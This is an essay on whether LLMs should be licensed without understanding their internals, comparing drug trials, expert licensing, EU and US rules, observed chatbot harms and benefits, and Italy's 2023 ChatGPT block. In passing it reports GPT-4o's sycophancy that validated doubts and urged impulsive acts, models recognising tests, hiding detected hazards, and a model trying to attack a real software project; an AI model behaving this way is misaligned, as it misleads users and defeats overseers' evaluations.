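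Progress could also be faster. AI systems already help label features, and Amodei expected researchers to automate the search for circuits, which people had been doing by hand. Much of the research does not need huge computing resources, so universities could do more of it if companies gave them access to their models. A government that imposed a halt could make that access a condition and fund the research.

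A regulator who didn't want to wait would have to settle for limits on harm in particular uses, supported by alarms based on the model's internal activity and by trials with real users. This is closer to how regulators treat drugs with unknown mechanisms than to what interpretability researchers would call understanding.

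## How opaque drugs, experts and machines are licensed

Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could say how it relieved pain until 1971. That year, the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and swelling. William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated ether as a general anaesthetic in public in 1846. Researchers have since found many proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still disagree about how this makes a person unconscious. Nobody can fully explain how paracetamol, the medicine in the earlier example of the feverish child, works either.

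Modern anaesthetics are a better precedent for licensing LLMs than aspirin, which reached pharmacies decades before regulators demanded controlled trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved sevoflurane, a widely used inhaled anaesthetic, in 1995 on evidence from trials in patients. Since 1962, US law has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works, but not to explain why. If nobody knows the mechanism, FDA rules only require the company to state this on the label.

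Drug regulators know a lot about a new medicine even when its mechanism is unknown. The company has to identify the molecule, show that every batch is the same, and measure how quickly the body absorbs and removes it. Human bodies are also fairly similar, so results from a few thousand patients usually carry over to the next million. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that a few thousand conversations with a chatbot are representative of later ones.

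### What the phases of a drug trial protect against

Drug companies first test a drug on cells and animals. In phase 1, they give rising doses to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, so that few are harmed if the drug is more poisonous in people than in animals. In London in 2006, six volunteers took TGN1412, an antibody that its makers had designed to stimulate a particular receptor on immune cells. The dose was about a five-hundredth of what had been safe in animals, yet all six suffered organ failure and survived. The makers knew what the antibody was supposed to do but still didn't prevent the injuries, though the small size of the trial limited how many people were hurt.

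Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease. It shows whether the drug seems to help and at what dose, so that companies don't expose thousands of people to a useless drug. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment. This comparison helps keep researchers from mistaking luck or natural recovery for a benefit, or from assuming a drug works because the theory behind it is plausible.

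Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this theory in the late 1980s, and 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Doctors understood quite well how the drugs affected the heartbeat, but had wrongly predicted how they would affect survival.

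After approval, in what is often called phase 4, researchers watch for harms too rare to show up earlier. A trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular injury shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Aspirin had been in use for eight decades when researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the liver and brain in children. Vane had explained how aspirin relieves pain nine years earlier, but nobody had predicted the link from his explanation.

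Drug licensing is in effect a permanent moratorium on new medicines, which ends for each drug when the company has shown enough benefit and tolerable harm. Supporters of a halt on LLMs can fairly point out that chatbots went from laboratory tests to hundreds of millions of users without anything like phase 2 and 3 trials, a gap that Rempel Garner and Marcus wanted to fill. But the comparison doesn't support requiring an explanation of how LLMs work before the halt can end.

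### The open-box argument

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest argument against that criterion. They accept the open-box principle, that evidence about a model's internals can make its use safer, for instance by showing whether the model is competent or relies on a coincidence in its training data. The fallacy is to treat this evidence as the decisive condition for deployment. They argue that an explanation is unnecessary if somebody can check the outputs independently. It's also insufficient, because a company could use a perfectly transparent model for the wrong task, with nobody watching for errors or responsible for them. They also cite the finding by Basu and colleagues that a model can detect hazards internally and still leave them out of its answers.

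They propose that regulators approve particular uses of an LLM instead of the model itself, because its abilities are so uneven. In a field experiment they cite, management consultants worked better and faster with AI on many tasks. But on one complex managerial problem, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than those without. Approving the model for everything would have allowed its use on the problem where it made consultants less accurate. Banning it would have lost the gains on the other tasks, which counts against a general deployment moratorium. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also proposes approving each deployment separately, using a score for risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, control and ease of audit.

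Konrad and colleagues' main precedent is the licensing of experts. A medical board licenses a surgeon on the basis of exams and supervised practice, without a theory of how she thinks. After that, it relies on records of how her patients fare, the threat of a malpractice suit, and the power to withdraw her licence. An examiner may ask her how a disease works, but not which neurons produced her answer. Konrad and colleagues conclude that requiring a mechanistic explanation of every AI system would be a different standard from the one for people, not a stricter version of it.

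They want "calibrated verification" instead of an explanation. It draws on four kinds of evidence: studies of the model's internals, tests of its behaviour, independent review, and input from experts and the people affected. Checks on the model's outputs may be formal, as when a computer verifies a proof; empirical, as in a clinical trial; or institutional, such as a review board for decisions about credit or prison. Their measure of whether enough verification is in place, *Verification Coverage*, has six components.

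### A chatbot for patients under the six-part rule

Suppose that a pharmacy chain wants to offer a chatbot for questions about children's fever medicines. Its application might look like this:

| Component | Question for the regulator | The pharmacy's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? | 97% of questions, and the rest go to a pharmacist | 1 |
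| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A calculator recomputes every dose from the child's weight and the strength of the syrup | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures or gradual changes after release? | Pharmacists read 500 random conversations a week | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The pharmacy chain | 1 |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? | Parents can ask a pharmacist to explain or correct an answer | 1 |
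| Revocation readiness | Has anyone decided in advance what would lead to withdrawal? | No | 0 |

Konrad and colleagues combine the scores by taking the lowest:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

where *d* is the deployment and each *v* is 1 if the component is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The pharmacy averages 0.83 but its minimum is 0, so it can't open the chatbot. An average would let a company make up for a missing safeguard by doing well on the others, but an excellent calculator is no help if nobody has the authority to switch off a faulty chatbot. The pharmacy could solve the problem quickly by naming a manager who must withdraw the chatbot after, say, two confirmed dosing errors in a month. It would then be eligible for approval, though the regulator could still refuse if the remaining risk seemed too high.

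If the pharmacy wanted the same model to diagnose rashes, it would have to apply again. No calculator can check a diagnosis, so the model would score 0 on verifier strength until a trial compared its answers with doctors' answers. If a use has no plausible check, Konrad and colleagues would let a model assist a named person who makes the decision, but not act on its own.

The yes-or-no scores hide difficult judgements, such as whether 97% is high enough or whether 500 conversations are enough. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 conversations, pharmacists reading 500 a week would see one about every 20 weeks on average. Konrad and colleagues answer the charge of false precision by insisting that regulators publish all six scores, use independent assessors and record disagreements. These precautions are sensible but don't determine how many injuries are acceptable, a question that most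 of the proposals for a halt also left open.

### Where the comparisons break down

Unlike a drug, an LLM can often detect that it is in a trial. Patients also know when they are in one, so researchers hide from them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Testers could do something similar with a chatbot by mixing their questions into ordinary traffic. This should work reasonably well for the pharmacy, where a tester's question looks just like one from a worried parent. It is less promising for an agent that might do something very harmful once in a million tasks, because monitoring would reveal the problem only after the harm.

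Because models may recognise when they are being tested, Konrad and colleagues call for several independent groups of evaluators and for monitoring after release. They concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. A regulator who accepts their argument would therefore still have to ask for some understanding of a powerful agent's internals if nobody can trust its behaviour in tests and a single failure would be too harmful to wait for.

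The comparison with surgeons is also less reassuring than it looks, because examiners can test a few of a surgeon's skills and assume the rest from what they know about people. They know that she gets tired, that she would fear losing her licence, and that anyone who can repair an artery can also count the letters in a word. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite research in which LLMs recognised letters but failed to count them reliably. They say they are comparing institutions, not minds, but those institutions work partly because the examiners and the candidate have the same kind of mind.

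A surgeon's mistakes also affect only her patients, while a flaw in an LLM can affect all its users at once. Konrad and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. That double standard may be reasonable if one algorithm replaces thousands of people who would have made different mistakes. But the risk of shared flaws is mainly a reason to monitor LLMs better and expand their use more slowly. A causal explanation would help to find such flaws, but so would a large enough trial.

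Trials also depend on the product staying the same, as the aspirin molecule has since 1899. Chatbots change often, and sometimes for the worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o, already in public use, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A regulator could require a new trial after every change, but if each trial took a year, patients would always have an outdated model. If the regulator approved changes without new trials, the original result would become less and less relevant.

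A drug has a limited list of approved uses too. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but then a doctor has made that decision. A parent can ask a general chatbot about a rash, a divorce and a poem within ten minutes, and no professional decides whether it is suitable for each use. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general purposes doesn't give anyone permission to use it for all of them, and that whoever builds it into consequential work should carry the duties. This rule is clear enough for the pharmacy, but less clear for a parent who runs an open-weight model at home and is both user and deployer. Konrad and colleagues admit that enforcement is harder with open models.

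Perhaps the most damaging reply is that the checks themselves are largely missing. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA (9.0%) had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Manufacturers of some of the other 630 devices may monitor them without mentioning it in those documents. But medicine has the best-known licensing system, and Konrad and colleagues say that this deficiency would directly block approval under their rule.

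They also rate the current rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each component. Every field has at least one low score: medicine and credit on monitoring, employment on withdrawal, self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure on appeals, and criminal justice on four of the six components. The ratings describe the rules, so a careful company could do better than its field, but many existing uses would presumably fail. The argument against waiting for an explanation leads to something like a partial deployment moratorium in sensitive fields. Companies could meet the criterion for ending this moratorium with existing methods, unlike the criterion for ending a halt until researchers understand the models.

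### Earlier calls to keep opaque systems out

In October 2017, before ChatGPT was released, the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, recommended that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" AI. The recommendation covered systems whose workings could not be explained, but also models that nobody had validated and products that vendors kept secret. The institute asked that such systems at a minimum be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could meet that minimum with a model that nobody could explain, so in practice the recommendation was fairly close to Konrad and colleagues' position.

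Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). Rudin objected to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it, arguing that a simpler model that always matched the original could replace it, and that people can't tell when to trust one that sometimes differs. Rudin preferred models simple enough for a person to follow, and denied that they are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income.

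The leading example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores, with cautions. Rudin compared it with a rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Konrad and colleagues cite a separate study of the same county in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs.

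Rudin suggested that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would have kept COMPAS out of the courts while still allowing most uses of LLMs, since no interpretable program can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. But it would affect parts of those uses. For example, a calculator can work out a dose of paracetamol from a child's weight, so a pharmacy should use the LLM to understand the parent's question and leave the arithmetic to the calculator. This argument for requiring transparency is the hardest to reject, because users would lose almost nothing.

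### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to imposing a duty to explain. It places special obligations on "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the business using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

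Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to help customers use the output sensibly, but not to give a causal account of the weights. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the Act as mandating explainability for high-risk systems, which is true only in a loose sense. It also notes that nobody has really solved how to use interpretability to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, so a regulator could hardly enforce a stricter duty. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives companies a checklist for complying with Article 13. One item is how they tell customers about the system's "residual opacity", which assumes that some opacity will remain when the product is on sale.

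Outside checks are also limited. Under *Article 43*, also in the European Commission's text, providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, without an independent body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in advance. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A rejected job applicant might learn how much the employer relied on an LLM's ranking, but not how the LLM produced it.

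None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reported that the date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could avoid the duties for a while by releasing its system early.

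If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the August 2028 date would apply. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical purposes, even if parents asked it the same questions. Other duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, under the timetable in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 113*. These mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, testing and reducing serious risks.

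US credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this applied equally to black-box algorithms. Konrad and colleagues note that the bureau has since withdrawn that guidance, but the requirement itself comes from the underlying law. In its guidance on software that advises medical professionals, the FDA considers whether they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. A doctor can do that by checking a cited trial without knowing how an LLM selected it, but a patient alone with a chatbot usually can't.

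The US government relies on companies' promises for the most capable models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an agreement of 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. The signatories should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. In early December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors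 have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these commitments requires developers to explain a model's internals in order to sell it. An auditor could approve the controls on a model that nobody understands, or find serious faults while the model stayed on sale. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a separate executive order from June, which told officials to design a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. A month would be long enough for many behavioural tests, but much too short to explain a leading model with today's tools.

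The value of the audits will depend heavily on who does them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Under the accord, the six companies hire their own auditors, whereas surgeons don't choose their own examiners. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even independent auditors may struggle.

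## What has been observed in use: harms and benefits

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed the company's tests. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and over the weekend staff saw that the model pleased users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. They changed its standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

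OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's *sycophancy*, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The update generally did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it now considers a mistake. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests before release measured it.

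A full theory of the model might have predicted how the changes would interact, but a set of test questions about flattery would probably have been enough to catch the problem, and OpenAI later decided to add one. A company that hadn't thought to test for flattery probably wouldn't have searched the weights for it either. The episode is a bigger problem for proposals to replace a halt with a small pilot, which would work only if the pilot measured the right harm. OpenAI did run a pilot, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

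### Chatbots and mental health

Lawyers and doctors have linked chatbots to much worse injuries. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and a complaint includes only what one side chose from what may be months of conversation.

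Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is right, OpenAI could have prevented the harm without first understanding the model, by having the chatbot refuse such requests and send the user to a doctor. The parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That offence is much older than LLMs, so ordinary law may already cover the harm, though in this case the parents sued only after their daughter had died.

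One doctors' report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so nobody can say how he would have fared without the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 survey reports. Of these, 44.9% described a chatbot user with a suspected first mental illness, and 32.4% mentioned an earlier illness. People who answer a survey about harm from chatbots aren't typical users, so these percentages don't show how risky chatbots are.

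The best count so far of chatbot-related psychosis comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, but the chatbot seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. The true number is probably higher, since a doctor has to hear about the chatbot and write it down. Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that chatbots' flattery is to blame, but growth in the number of users could also explain it, and Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish the cause.

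They also say that their figure agrees with one from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users. The agreement is loose, because OpenAI's share is five times as large and includes people whose illness has nothing to do with the chatbot. Among 1.2 billion users, that share would be 840,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, but a company whose chatbot talks to that many people in such a state has a strong reason to test how it responds to them.

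Randomised experiments are better evidence of cause, though they study milder effects. According to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People given the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people and more likely to go back to the chatbot.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warmer and others colder by altering the model's internal numbers. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. People still felt sadder about parting from the warm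 versions, and a month of conversations did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. Developers who train a chatbot on people's first reactions, as OpenAI partly did, will therefore tend to make it warmer than people want in the long run.

Kirk and colleagues needed an interpretability method to set the dose precisely, but they learned about the harm by observing people. The more serious danger was also foreseeable without understanding how the weights work. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review that finds no proof yet that chatbots cause psychosis, notes that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility in 2023. He thought that realistic conversations with chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them, and that the technology's complexity left room for paranoia. Public ignorance of how chatbots work may therefore do some harm directly, though a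 scientific explanation would be unlikely to persuade someone who already believes that the chatbot is sending secret messages.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that AI psychosis arises from a combination of the user's vulnerability, long hours of use, and the model's tendency to flatter and invent facts. Developers can test for this with long simulated conversations. In studies that Bergson and colleagues cite, GPT-4o did particularly badly in such conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. OpenAI evidently made some progress without being able to explain its models.

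*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of a halt. The study blocked AI assistants for 625 active ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and others for one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group met more people, and their loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Their general well-being and the time they spent working did not change significantly.

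These results modestly support using chatbots less. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people who rely on AI most. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The participants' friends and colleagues also kept their chatbots, which they would not under a national halt. Zhao and colleagues doubt that complete abstention is practical or desirable and would prefer assistants that encourage people to talk to each other.

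### What people would lose

Chatbots can also improve mental health. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 university students to an AI programme for psychological support, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, and again three months later, the AI group had improved more than either other group on anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction. Under a deployment moratorium, researchers could still run this trial, but universities could not act on the results by offering the programme to their students.

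Most of the evidence about benefits comes from studies of people at work, and the results depend heavily on the task. In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, management consultants using GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster on tasks within its abilities. On a problem outside its abilities, using it made them 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Models have improved so much since then that a current one might well solve that problem. But the consultants couldn't tell when to distrust the model, and users face the same difficulty with every new version. The consultants needed to know which tasks the model would fail, which researchers can partly find out by testing it on many tasks. An account of its internals would have helped them only if it identified those same tasks.

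*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per developer, which rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The tools were not assigned at random, so some of the rise might have happened without them. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for the tools without limit. In its older code, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

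The developers improved gradually over about nine months of use, so a firm that had to stop for a few years would probably lose some of their skill as well as the tool. The company also came to depend on AI to check AI's work. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence about faults that take years to cause trouble. With fewer people reading the code, fewer will be able to repair it if the models are withdrawn.

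More code doesn't necessarily give the public more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Counting lines of code would therefore greatly overestimate what customers would lose in a halt. A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain for one technology in a few years, and supporters of a halt have to count its loss against their proposal.

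### The fear of misuse

Understanding a model would do least to prevent deliberate misuse, because a chatbot that gives a malicious person accurate help is working as designed. One long-standing fear is that chatbots will give beginners dangerous skills in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half of them could use leading mid-2025 models with some safety filters switched off, and the other half had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

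This result is good news about those models, and it surprised the experts, who had forecast success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on a computer instead of in a laboratory and found that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

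The result is also weak evidence about later models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, and users may have become better at getting help from models. The participants were beginners, so the trial can't show how much a model helps a team of experts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

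METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and continuing to release models in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for companies that spend hundreds of millions on a model. If a trial found a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. METR accepts that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, so the proposal supports continued use of ChatGPT much better than it supports publishing the weights of a comparable model.

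### Does release teach what laboratories cannot?

Opponents of a halt often argue that developers learn things from public use that they could not learn in a laboratory. OpenAI concluded from its withdrawn update that real-world use helps it spot problems. It also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, a change that would have been hard to study in a laboratory before it happened.

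Rare harms also support the argument that some effects are hard to study before release. At the rate Bergson and colleagues found, a trial of 3,000 psychiatric patients would include, on average, 0.4 cases. Long-term effects are also hard to study in advance. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, and researchers could not have recruited such users before ChatGPT was released.

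The usual reply is that this turns the public into test subjects who never agreed to take part. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that an ethics board approved the plan for a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of how chatbots affect loneliness, and that participants gave explicit consent and received $100 each. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. But OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who didn't know about the update could not refuse it.

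Companies of all kinds learn from their customers without asking for formal consent, as restaurants do when they try out a new dish. This is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts emails, but much harder to defend for one that advises a person in a psychotic episode, who is badly placed to judge the advice or stop using the product. OpenAI has since proposed a test stage for volunteers before some releases. This would answer much of the complaint about consent, and it would have caught the flattery if somebody had measured it.

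People also learn less from public use than they could. In Gans's model of learning by use, the regulator may discover a harm simply because people are using the technology, but in reality somebody has to look for it. GPT-4o had been public for more than two years when Bergson and colleagues published their count, which they had to get from hospital notes. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* calls for independent long-term studies and open monitoring after release.

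Mass use can make the effects of LLMs harder to study, because it leaves fewer non-users for comparison. Zhao and colleagues point out that this will make experiments that introduce people to AI more difficult. The trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared several ways of using a chatbot but had no group without one, so it could not show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot. A staged release would preserve a group of non-users for a while.

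Laboratory tests can also reveal dangers before the public encounters them. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm and proposed tighter internet controls and live monitoring, neither of which depends on explaining the model.

### Harms that observation would miss

Every study described here could miss some large harms. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and that regular chatbot use raises this to 33. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 36,000 extra cases a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a year-long randomised trial would need about 5.5 million people in each group. Researchers could search national health records instead, but much else in people's lives has changed since 2022, and it would be easy to attribute a 10% rise to any of those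 changes.

Slow harms are difficult to measure because people drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, but only 439 people answered the second survey. The analysis corrected for the dropouts statistically, but no correction can fully show how the other 743 were doing. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

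Short trials avoid some of these problems but may end too early. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks did not feel significantly more competent or independent at the end. Two weeks later they did, although by then nearly a third of the original participants were missing. If the effects of a two-week break can take a month to appear, we can learn very little from a trial of that length about how growing up with a chatbot affects a child.

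Diffuse harms are spread thinly over many people, including some who never use a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, finds evidence of dependence and of chatbots displacing human contact in some groups, but no measurement of the effect on a whole population. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of written answers from people who gave up AI mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The study did not include those friends and relatives, and a survey of chatbot users would also miss a grandmother who is lonelier because nobody rings her for recipes any more.

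## Where access was blocked, and what law can reach

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing what they type, so the order was in effect a ban. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. It restored access on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). This is the best-studied case of a whole country losing access to a chatbot already in use there.

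The Garante acted ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, but it also held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. When it later fined the company, the Garante (2024) recalled two more grounds for the order: ChatGPT had given false information about people, and the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. Like Amnesty's later proposal, the order concerned how OpenAI handled data, not whether anyone understood the model.

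After a video meeting and two letters from OpenAI, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which the company had to meet by 30 April to resume service in Italy. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of personal data, let people object to that use, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations. It also had to ask users in Italy for their age. The other two conditions, a stricter age check and a publicity campaign, could be met later.

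Two conditions came close to requiring some understanding of the model. The notice had to describe "the logic underlying the processing", which a general account of how OpenAI trains its models could presumably satisfy. OpenAI also had to correct false statements about people on request, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible. The Garante was evidently willing to let ChatGPT return even if nobody could find and change a single fact among the model's billions of weights.

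OpenAI met the conditions mostly with web pages and forms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes a new information page that also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might be in the training text. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a form that let all European users, not just Italians, keep their chats out of training. The Garante still wanted real age verification, because the new check relied on whatever age a user typed in. The block ended after four weeks, largely because the Garante had asked for specific changes that a company could make in that time.

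### What the block did to work and share prices

Economists used the block to estimate what people lose without ChatGPT. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days:

$$\text{effect} = (I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where *I* is average output in Italy and *C* is average output in the comparison countries. This removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

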